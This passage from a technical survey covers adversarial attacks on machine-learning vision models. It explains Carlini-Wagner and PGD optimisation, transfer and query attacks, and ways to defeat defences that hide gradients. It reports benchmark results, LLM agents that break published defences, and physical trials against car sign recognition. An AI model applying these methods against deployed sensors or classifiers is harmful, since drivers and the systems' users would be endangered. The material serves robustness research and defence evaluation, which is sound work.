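PGD suits a test in which the tester sets the budget. An attacker who wants the least visible change, or a researcher measuring how close the nearest error lies, needs the other kind of search. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest d that makes a model output a chosen label t. Whether the model outputs t is a yes-or-no matter, which gives a gradient search nothing to follow. They therefore replaced it with a quantity that falls gradually as t catches up with the leading class:

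m(x') = max(highest score of any other class − score of t, −κ).

In the toy classifier from the beginning, with "cat" as the target, m starts at 437.9 + 96.8 = 534.7 and reaches zero when "cat" draws level with "dog". The attack then minimises

‖d‖₂² + c·m(x + d).

The first term keeps the change small, the second pushes the input towards the wrong label, and the constant c balances the two. If c is too small, the change stays small but the label never changes. If c is too large, the search reaches the wrong label with a larger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest c that succeeds, repeating the whole attack for each value. The constant κ is normally zero. Raising it makes the search continue until t leads by a margin of κ, which requires a larger change but places the adversarial example further past the boundary.

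The pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), where the function tanh always gives a value between −1 and 1. The search can then give w any value and the image remains valid, so the pixels don't need to be trimmed after each step.

They tried seven versions of m. Those based on probabilities instead of raw scores often did badly, because a confident model gives t a probability so close to zero that small changes hardly move it. For one of them, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, roughly half a million times as large, so no single c worked for the whole search. Raw scores change more evenly. On a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images. This supports the weaker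 form of the linear account, in which a score keeps moving the same way while the path crosses many internal borders.

The table below compares targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 network with 80% accuracy. Each method searched for the smallest L-infinity change that would succeed. The sizes of these changes are averaged over each method's successes and converted here to levels out of 255. "Iterative" is a multi-step version of the fast gradient sign method, closely related to PGD.

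| Attack | Random target: success | Random target: change | Hardest target: success | Hardest target: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 3.3 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Iterative | 100% | 3.6 | 100% | 5.9 |
| Fast gradient sign | 51% | 7.4 | 1% | 87 |

Most of the gain came from taking more than one step. The more elaborate objective improved only modestly on the iterative method under this norm, and when the attacker could pick the easiest target, the iterative method found slightly smaller changes. The more elaborate objective had a larger advantage under the L2 norm and when changes were measured by the number of pixels altered. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner changed 16 of 784 pixels on average to reach a random target, while an earlier method that selects pixels two at a time needed 45 to 56. Their method instead starts with every pixel free to change and repeatedly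 freezes the one that contributes least, until it can no longer find a successful attack.

On ImageNet, the attacks could give a photograph any chosen label by flipping only the lowest bit of each colour value, a change of one level out of 255. The search treats pixel values as continuous, but image files store whole numbers, so the results have to be rounded. With changes this small, rounding sometimes spoiled an attack, but a further search that adjusted one value at a time always repaired it.

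These methods also work when the starting image is meaningless. Carlini and Wagner started with a black image and found small changes that made their classifier output each of the ten digits, although a person could not recognise a digit in any of the results. Goodfellow and colleagues added one gradient step to random noise and got a CIFAR-10 network to report the class they wanted in 75.3% of attempts on average. The rate varied from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. An attacker can therefore use the same technique to make a model report an object where there is none, as well as to make it mislabel one that is there.

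The amount of computation an attack needs varies enormously. In their comparison of objectives, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 searches of 10,000 steps for each image, or 200,000 gradient computations, although 1,000 steps per search were usually almost enough. Hummel and colleagues' PGD attack took 20 gradient computations per image. Training their classifier took 120,000 computations of a similar kind, because they passed 60,000 images through it twice. Anyone with the resources to train a small model can therefore attack one with very little computation, unless they are searching for the smallest possible change.

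### Recent measurements

Ordinary training still leaves image classifiers open to these attacks. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) reports that PGD reduced the accuracy of a normally trained six-layer network on CIFAR-10 to 5%.

In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested larger models under the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. For small photographs, whose values each range from 0 to 1, they limited the total change to 4. An attacker could change four of the 3,072 values by the full range, or 1,020 values by one level (1/255) each. Three white-box attacks succeeded on 89% to 97% of correctly classified images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. On ImageNet, with a limit of 20, they succeeded on 86% to 90%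 of images for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 64% to 76% for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. These are all standard research architectures several years old, so the results show that the weakness persists in widely used designs, but they don't show how the newest commercial systems would do.

The transformer's lower figures may be partly due to weaknesses in the attacks. Shirian and colleagues repeated each test with an extra limit on how far any single value could move. One attack on the transformer then succeeded more often, at 67.25% instead of 63.50%. An extra limit can only reduce an attacker's options, so the attack without the limit must have missed adversarial examples it could have found. The success rates are therefore lower bounds on the models' vulnerability.

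Attacks under an L1 budget tend to concentrate on a few values, which leaves visible specks, but they can succeed without doing so. In all 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, the attacks kept at least 95% of their success when no value could change by more than 32 levels, and in some cases when none could change by more than 2. This worked only if the search applied the limit from the start. Trimming a finished perturbation to the same limit reduced success by up to 88 percentage points more, because the search could no longer spread the lost change over other pixels.

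Hummel and colleagues' second experiment shows how much an attack's success depends on how the attacker searches for changes. They tested a text classifier that recognised spam with 98.75% accuracy, using changes they had chosen in advance, such as "netw0rk" for "network", extra spaces and a polite closing phrase. The estimated probability of spam usually changed only slightly, and no message passed as legitimate. The researchers conclude that vulnerability differs strongly between images and text. But they used the model to compute the image changes and guessed the text changes, so the comparison cannot show whether the difference comes from the type of data or the type of attack.

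### Models that describe images

A multimodal model takes a picture together with a question or instruction and writes its answer as text. In a common design, one network, the image encoder, turns the pixels into lists of numbers, and a language model uses these to produce the answer word by word. An attacker with the weights can calculate how each pixel affects the probability of each word. PGD then needs only a new loss. To make the model describe a dog as a cat, the attacker writes down the false caption and lowers

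L(x) = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ),

where pₖ is the probability that the model gives to the k-th word of the caption after seeing the image and the words before it. An attacker without the weights could instead alter the picture so that a publicly available image encoder produces nearly the same numbers for it as for a photograph of a cat, and hope that the target model uses a similar encoder.

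An attack's success is harder to measure on a model that describes images than on a classifier, because a description has no single right answer and one false detail in an otherwise correct paragraph may or may not matter to the user. The user may also learn the truth by asking a second question about the same picture. Shirian, Zou, Hummel and their colleagues all tested models with fixed lists of labels, so their success rates don't measure how often an attack on a caption would work. The same method still applies, because models that describe images also compute their answers from pixels through steps that have gradients.

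### Attacks without access to the model

A black-box attacker can rely on transfer or on queries. For transfer, the attacker can use any white-box method on the substitute model, which need not match the target exactly. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 3,072 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, the best perturbation moved the score by 0.96, and random noise typically moved it by 0.017. If a substitute has the right sign for only 60% of the weights, the 40% with the wrong sign cancel an equal number with the right sign. The remaining 20% still move the score by 0.19, about eleven times as much as noise does.

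Goodfellow and colleagues also describe adversarial examples as filling broad regions in certain directions instead of lying at isolated points. To test how often different models make the same mistakes, they created adversarial examples using a deep digit classifier and gave them to two other models. When a simple linear-style classifier and the deep classifier both made a mistake, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network and the deep classifier, the figure was 54.3%. They suggest that all these models partly resemble the same linear classifier, which explains many of the errors but, as they acknowledge, not all of them.

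They also averaged the answers of twelve networks. Perturbations computed against all twelve gave the combined model an error rate of 91.1%, and perturbations computed against only one still gave it 87.9%. Mądry and colleagues, however, found that transfer between networks weakened as the networks grew larger, and that the gradients of separately trained networks then resembled each other less.

Transfer attacks can succeed even where white-box attacks fail. Zou and colleagues trained classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which the model guesses labels and receives a reward for correct ones. PGD left such a network with 56% accuracy, compared with 5% for the ordinary version. But adversarial examples made on ordinary models considerably reduced these networks' accuracy. The training had made the gradients too small and unstable for a search to follow, but had not removed the adversarial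 examples.

A query attack instead sends the target many inputs and uses its outputs to guide the attack. ZOO, an early example, estimates the gradient one input value at a time. The attacker records the score with the value raised slightly and again with it lowered slightly, then divides the difference in scores by the distance between the two settings. For an image with 3,072 values, one estimate of the full gradient takes 6,144 queries, and twenty PGD steps would take about 123,000. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels, a single estimate takes more than half a million. Square Attack needs fewer queries because it tries random changes within the perturbation budget instead of estimating gradients.

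Query attacks are easier when the service returns scores, because scores show even slight progress, whereas a label alone usually stays the same until the attack has succeeded. Query attacks are also easier to detect than transfer attacks. The operator of an online service can count requests and notice thousands of nearly identical images, while an attacker who works on a substitute model needs to send only the finished image. A query attack requires a target that returns its output to the attacker, which a hostile military sensor does not do.

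### How much the attacker needs to know

White-box and black-box attacks are the two ends of a range of attacker knowledge. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested the cases in between in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Defense. They trained a simple convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 73% accuracy and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, allowing changes to every pixel. Except in the white-box case, the attacker had to build a substitute model and rely on the attack transferring to the target. Where the attacker lacked a piece of information, the researchers assumed the attacker guessed it wrong.

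| What the attacker knows | Fall in accuracy (points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 65 | 8% |
| Architecture and training data | 63 | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so the defender's model was close to useless in every case. Hiding only the weights from the attacker preserved 2 points of accuracy, and hiding the architecture and training data as well preserved another 8. The one-point gap between attackers who knew only the architecture and those who knew only the data is too small to show which knowledge helps more. Zhang and colleagues advise the department to protect its model parameters and training data first, but secrecy helped little in this experiment, and they describe the attacker's advantage from such details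 as minor.

They caution that they chose a simple model and dataset to show that knowledge can make a difference, and that results will vary from case to case. They recommend that the department repeat the study on the models it actually uses. The 73% accuracy is low for CIFAR-10 because the experiment required many models, so they picked a small one that trained quickly. The architectures are also unclear, because the main text gives the defender's network 64 hidden layers and the wrongly guessed one 32, while a note describes the network as having three layers. The numbers probably refer to something else, such as filters per layer, in which case the wrongly guessed architecture closely resembled the right one.

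Zhang and colleagues suggest that the black-box attack did so well because the CIFAR-10 pictures are so alike that the attacker's model came out very similar to the defender's. To test this, they blurred the attacker's training images, as if the two sides had used different cameras. The attack became only 2 percentage points weaker, leaving the defender's model with 20% accuracy. But blurring is a mild difference. An opponent attacking a system that recognises vehicles from the air would have to collect and label suitable aerial photographs without knowing which vehicles, sensors or places the defender's data covered. The experiment shows that a substitute trained on similar data works nearly as well as the original, but it doesn't test how hard similar data is to get.

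### Access to the pixels

All of these attacks assume that the altered input values reach the model unchanged. This is realistic when the attacker supplies the file, for example by uploading a picture to a service that filters images or checks identity documents. Even then, the service may resize or compress the picture first, which would alter the precisely computed perturbation.

Changing a model's digital input directly is much harder when the defender owns the camera. Zhang and colleagues note that the attacker would then have to break into the defender's computer network and change the data between the sensor and the model. Such an intruder could make subtle changes and stay hidden, but could also do more destructive things than mislead a classifier. An attacker outside the network can alter the input only by changing the scene in front of the sensor.

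## Digital experiments: how well defences hold

An ordinary image classifier loses nearly all its accuracy under a multi-step white-box attack. Researchers have published hundreds of defended models, but many defences that looked strong at first failed against attacks designed for them. Adversarial training has remained more effective than other defences, although it still leaves many errors under attack and makes the model less accurate on unaltered images.

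### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, minimises the average loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + d, y) ].

E stands for the average over training images x with correct labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the training software approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For each batch of images, it runs PGD against the current weights and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The next batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed.

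For a linear classifier, the exact solution to the inner problem is the largest shift given by the linear argument. Training therefore favours weights that increase the right class's lead by more than they increase the shift an attacker can cause. In the earlier two-feature example, the model would have to rely on feature A and give up feature B, which is more accurate but fragile.

Adversarial training also needs much more computing than ordinary training. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), three standard versions ran a ten-step attack on every training image. This takes ten gradient computations per image plus one to adjust the weights, about eleven times as many as ordinary training. A one-step attack reduces the total to two per image. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared the two approaches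 on CIFAR-100. At a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 22.68% with a one-step method called N-FGSM and 23.78% with ten-step PGD. At 32/255, the figures were 0% and 4.13%. One-step training can collapse in this way when the network learns to withstand the one-step attack used in training but not stronger attacks.

Longer training does not always help either. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes "robust overfitting", in which robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first planned cut in the size of weight adjustments, then falls significantly as training continues.

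### The cost in clean accuracy

*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) directly compares ordinary and adversarial training on ImageNet, using the same three network designs for both. With ordinary training, the networks classified 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65% of unaltered photographs correctly. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists the adversarially trained versions at 72.34%, 74.04% and 73.76%. Accuracy fell by 8 to 9 percentage points, or about a tenth of its original level.

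Most papers on robust models don't report how their accuracy compares with that of ordinary models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) therefore compares all 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, using published accuracy figures. Under L-infinity budgets, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the gap was 17.5 points. About half of these comparisons use a similar design because nobody has published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap falls to 14.0 points, but the other two hardly change.

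How much accuracy a robust model appears to lose depends heavily on which ordinary model it is compared with. The most robust ImageNet model on RobustBench scores 78.62% on clean images, which is above the leaderboard's own reference, an old ResNet-50 with 76.52%, but well below the 91.0% of the best ordinary model in Bunzel's data. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% and the most robust one 93.68%, so the robust model makes about thirteen times as many errors on unaltered images. Comparing against the best ordinary models overstates the effect of adversarial training, because the models also differ in design and training data, but it is the relevant comparison for a buyer who could choose either.

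Combining an ordinary network with a robust one recovers some of the loss. One such combination on RobustBench has 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Many other defences made the input gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, an effect called gradient masking. It also occurred by accident in the neural networks that seemed to resist evasion in the early PDF experiments and in the classifiers that Zou and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning.

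Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the classifier sees it. A value of 115 becomes 128, and so do 114 and 116. A tiny change has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot use it to choose a change. The model would therefore appear robust in a standard test. But if the attacker lowers the value by 8 levels to 107, it rounds to 96, so the defence has turned a change of 8 levels into one of 32.

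An attacker who knows about the rounding can run the real model forwards but compute the gradient as if the rounding step passed its input through unchanged. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), and it gives an approximate gradient that the attacker can still use. If the defence instead makes random changes to each input, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. The attacker can also craft inputs against an undefended model and rely on them to transfer to the defended one. All three are adaptive attacks, meaning they are designed with knowledge of the defence.

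*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of the evaluation literature with accompanying test software, recounts the main cases. Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack defeated defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities output by the first. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues identified "obfuscated gradients" as a systematic fault and broke seven defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading conference in the field.

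The problem has continued. Diffusion-based purification adds noise to an input, then uses an image generator to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that earlier tests had computed the gradient through the generator incorrectly and sampled too few random draws. With both errors corrected, the defence's robustness collapsed, even when it took a majority vote over several purified copies. Li and colleagues found masking in TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, under some training settings. Developers can therefore hide the gradient unintentionally and be misled about how robust their defence is.

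### AutoAttack and what it misses

Adaptive attacks take expert time, and two experts may design different ones, which makes results hard to compare. Croce and Hein therefore assembled AutoAttack in 2020 as a fixed test with no settings to tune. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth is the query-based Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if the model still labels it correctly after all four. Talluri reports that Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended models and, in all but one case, found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10 points.

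A small example from Croce and colleagues shows why the test combines several attacks. One robust model classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 pictures correctly before any attack. Ordinary PGD left 29 correct, and the first of AutoAttack's PGD versions left 27. The second version fooled the model on one of those 27, leaving 26.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and generally accepts only models that have non-zero gradients, give the same answer every time for the same input, and do not run an optimisation while classifying. Croce and colleagues explain that defences which break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder, although the benchmark allows exceptions that come with a proof. They also welcome adaptive attacks from others and publish the lowest accuracy found for each model.

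Those extra attacks have mattered most for components that developers add to a model after adversarial training. In three cases on RobustBench, AutoAttack suggested that the added component had helped, and a further attack removed the whole gain:

| Component added | Robust accuracy before | After, by AutoAttack | After, by best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
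| MeanSparse, on another model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse sets small variations in a network's internal signals to zero, and a neural ODE replaces some layers with a differential equation. The attacker bypassed MeanSparse with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), and bypassed the neural ODE with adversarial examples transferred from the model it was built on. In both cases, the original adversarial training could account for all the remaining robustness.

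Some older entries did much worse. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 have clean accuracy of 89% to 94% but robust accuracy of 0% to 1.35%, although two of them had appeared at major conferences. Another, k-Winners-Take-All, had robust accuracy of 18.50% under AutoAttack, but this fell to 7.40% when testers restarted Square Attack 30 times.

AutoAttack remains the usual standard. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls it "widely considered as the most reliable evaluation benchmark". That paper reports that adding its component to a small network raised accuracy against a set of attacks by 4.99%, with a modest loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Given the record of such components, a gain of this size needs to be confirmed with an adaptive attack. Talluri also cites a newer attack by Guo and colleagues that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of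 20 defended models.

### Agents that attack published defences

If software could design adaptive attacks, testing a defence would need less expert time. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents built on large language models can break published defences without human help. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of defences written as exercises with simple code, but only 37% of real defences in the code researchers had released.

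Success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on the real defences. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises but 13% of the real defences, and its Claude Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%. Both models are well over a year old, and more recent ones may do better. Even with a 37% success rate, an agent is useful for finding weak defences cheaply, but its failure to break a defence is only weak evidence that the defence is secure. Such agents would also reduce the expertise an attacker needs, if the attacker can get the defence's code.

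### The best results so far

The table gives the highest robust accuracy and the same model's clean accuracy. It excludes any robust accuracy that a stronger attack has lowered below a rival's. All budgets use the L-infinity norm.

| Test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (RobustBench) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 (RobustBench) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 (RobustBench) | 78.62% | 59.68% |
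| ImageNet, 4/255 (not on RobustBench) | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The last row comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, in which Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a very large vision transformer on web images. To save computing, they used only two or three attack steps and showed the model most of its 5.12 billion training samples at 84 by 84 pixels, about a seventh of the pixels in a standard ImageNet input.

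Published figures for the "most robust" model differ because the sources measure different things. VanillaBench ranks models by AutoAttack alone, which puts the MeanSparse versions first, with robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. RobustBench gives the same two models 73.10% and 58.92% because it uses the strongest known attack. Neither source includes the model by Wang and colleagues. A caption in VanillaBench gives a range of 27% to 64% robust accuracy for CIFAR-10, which cannot be right because the paper's text gives the top model 75.28%.

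Bunzel notes that the newest models on RobustBench date from 2024, so the leaderboard may not reflect more recent work. The models it does cover have clearly become more robust over the years. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model has 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a model from October 2020 reached 65.87%, and the best one from 2024 reached 73.71%. An attacker with full knowledge of the 2024 model can still make it misclassify about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise label correctly.

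### Can larger models close the gap?

Much of the improvement came from scale. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* observes that the best models are often very large and come from industrial laboratories with big computing budgets. The current CIFAR-10 leader, described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

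Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness depends on model size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images. From these trends, they predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will grow slowly and level off near 90%, and they consider it impractical to improve much on their own result by scaling alone. They also showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their best model. From this small test, they estimate that human accuracy also levels off near 90%, because some changes within the budget produce pictures that no longer match their original labels. Even at 8/255, then, a small change can alter the true answer for some CIFAR-10 pictures, and a model with 100% robust accuracy would have to give answers that people consider wrong.

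*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* looked at cruder changes that need no access to the model, such as random noise, masks over parts of the picture, and changes of style. Ten times as much training data reduced the success of these attacks by about 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large reduced it by about 13.4%. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets did better than others trained on far more data. None of these changes were optimised against the model, so the results cannot show how much scale helps against a gradient attack.

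### Proofs instead of attacks

A robust accuracy of 73.71% means that known attacks failed on that share of images. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the model's answer. Randomised smoothing, which Talluri credits to Cohen and colleagues, provides this proof for changes measured by L2 distance and works with almost any classifier.

The method makes many copies of the input, adds independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every value, classifies each copy, and returns the most frequent label. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. If an attacker moves the original image by an L2 distance r, the noisy copies of the old and new images still overlap. Whatever the underlying classifier is, the attacker can at worst lower the leader's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA)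 − r/σ) and raise the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations. These become equal at

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The label cannot change within that radius. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. If the attacker moves the image by 0.5, the leading label still has a probability of at least 61%.

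An L2 radius of 0.64 guarantees little when every pixel may change. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the radius allows an equal change to all of them of at most 0.64/√3,072, or about 0.0116. That is just under 3/255, compared with the usual test budget of 8/255. A standard 224 by 224 ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so the same radius allows an equal change of less than half a colour level in each.

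Guaranteeing 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with the same noise would require a radius of 1.74 and a probability of about 99.975% for the leading label. The defender can't calculate this probability directly for a deep network, so they have to estimate it by classifying noisy copies. To establish it with 99.9% confidence, more than 27,000 copies would all have to receive the same label. More noise would increase the radius for a given probability, but a standard deviation of 0.5 is already half the range from black to white, and heavier noise makes the picture harder to classify. The guarantee also covers only the stability of the label, so a wrong label can be certified.

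Other methods calculate limits on a network's output for all inputs within the budget. RobustBench lists one model trained for this purpose, with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack leaves it with 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, less than half that of the leading model. Proofs also depend on the software that produces them, and Talluri cites work by He and colleagues that found bugs in three established verification programs.

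### What a fixed budget leaves untested

RobustBench tests each model at a single budget per norm, but a real attacker may be willing to make larger changes. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, ten-step adversarial training of a small network gave 46.95% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The score at 8/255 alone doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls as the budget grows, which is why Biggio and Roli recommended plotting accuracy over a range of budgets.

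A model that is robust under one norm may not be robust under another. The ImageNet model by Wang and colleagues kept 71.0% accuracy under the L-infinity attack and 70.4% under L2, but only 46.7% under L1. Talluri describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average results had improved.

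Adversarial training can make a model less accurate in fog, even when no attacker is involved. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained ones classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across the full set of artificial corruptions, which also includes noise and blur. But a buyer who picked a model by its robust accuracy could end up with one that works much worse in fog.

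The standard test also assumes that the attacker sets the exact pixel values of one still image and that the model only has to classify that image. It does not cover adversarial patches. A deployed system may have to find an object before classifying it, track it over many frames, or compare the camera's result with another sensor's. RobustBench scores do not show whether these extra steps would stop an attack or give the attacker more to exploit.

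## Physical trials with cameras, radar and audio

Researchers have tried to mislead models through sensor input, using road signs, a Jeep, miniature military vehicles, simulated radar and recorded voices. In one trial, a car missed an altered stop sign on every run. None of the printed patterns tested in a desert trial worked as intended.

### Making a pattern survive the camera

Printing and photographing a perturbation alter it before it reaches the model. The printer changes the colours, sunlight brightens some areas, and the camera captures the pattern from an angle the attacker did not choose. When the camera is far enough away, several details of the pattern merge into a single pixel.

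A small camera shift can reverse the effect of a perturbation on the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of 0.01 or −0.01. Suppose the signs of the weights alternate from one column of pixels to the next. The best perturbation then consists of fine stripes and moves the score by 0.96. If the camera points one pixel too far to the left, almost every stripe falls on a weight of the opposite sign, and the score moves nearly as far in the opposite direction. The average effect over the two positions is close to zero.

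Athalye and colleagues addressed this problem in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018) by optimising a pattern over many simulated views, a method they call expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for the pattern p that solves

max over p of E[ L(A(x, p, t), y) ].

Here x is a background image, t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a shift, or a change of size or brightness, and A(x, p, t) is the picture that results from placing the pattern p in the scene under that transformation. L is the model's loss for the right answer y, and E is the average over images and transformations. At each step, the software draws a new image and transformation, computes the gradient for the resulting picture, and adjusts the pattern slightly, keeping every colour value within the range a printer can handle. Zhang and colleagues cite the most famous result, a 3D-printed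 turtle whose surface pattern made a computer vision model classify it as a rifle.

A single pattern that has to work in every view can do no better in any one of them than the best perturbation for that view alone. The average also covers only the changes that the attacker simulates, so a pattern optimised for sizes between half and double the original may fail at a tenth of the original size.

### Road signs

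RP2, a 2018 attack by Eykholt and colleagues, alters a real sign with computed stickers. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists RP2's published success rates as 63.5% against the model the stickers were computed for and 18.9% against other models. In 2020, Povolny and Trivedi put tape on a speed-limit sign. *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a technical note by Yu and Chopra from the US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center, describes that change as small but visually obvious and reports that it also degraded a model's performance.

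*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful attack on a commercial system. It reports that printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled a car's recognition system in real driving, although the researchers had no access to the model. Some later attacks do not use printed material. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites one that uses infrared laser reflections.

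Success against one system is weak evidence of success against others, so Wang and colleagues tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise 25 mph speed-limit signs, which gave five pairings of car and sign. The researchers reproduced RP2 and two later attacks, all of which had transferred between models in earlier physical tests. They computed each attack on two substitute detectors, which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector and car-sign pairing. They drove towards each altered sign three times at 5 mph in bright sun, starting about 50 metres away.

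Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked and two worked on all three runs. Both successful combinations hid a stop sign from the same car, and one of them used RP2. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Three runs are too few to rule out an occasional success, since an attack that works a third of the time still has a 30% chance of failing three times in a row. But if the attacks worked as often as the original papers suggest, many more than two combinations would have succeeded at least once.

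Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory may be a major reason. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. These systems apparently store a sign and its location until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it.

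Suppose that the approach to a sign consists of m stretches of road, each long enough for the car to store the sign, and that the attack works in stretch j with probability fⱼ. If the stretches are independent, the attack hides a real sign all the way with probability

f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ.

An attacker who wants the car to see a false sign needs only one success, which has the probability

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ).

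If the attacker has a 50% chance of success in each of five stretches, they hide a real sign 3% of the time but create a false one 97% of the time.

Wang and colleagues applied the formula to outdoor measurements of the three attacks against the detectors they were designed for. RP2 hid a stop sign in every frame from 25 to 30 metres away but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres. Its average over all distances was 56.8%, but the formula gives 6.6%. For the other two attacks, the rates fell from 87.1% to 45.1% and from 47.5% to 5.2%. These results depend on how long a car needs to see a sign before storing it. One second was enough in the tests, and the researchers averaged over times from 0.05 seconds to one second. At 30 mph, the measurements for RP2 give about 15% if the car needs one second and 2% if it needs half a second.

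Memory cannot fully explain these failures, because all six attacks also failed on the fourth car, which no longer retained the stop sign after 20 seconds in any memory test. The low test speed also helped the defender. A car doing 5 mph takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, which gives it many chances to recognise the sign. At 30 mph it takes less than four seconds, so the attacks might do somewhat better in ordinary traffic.

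The trial on real cars covered only attempts to hide signs. For one of the three attacks, Wang and colleagues also measured a version that creates false stop signs. Its success rate, calculated with the formula, was 64.2% against six academic detectors that the attacker had no access to, compared with 12.4% for the version that hides signs. If commercial cars behave the same way, false signs are a greater danger than hidden ones.

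### A Jeep seen from above

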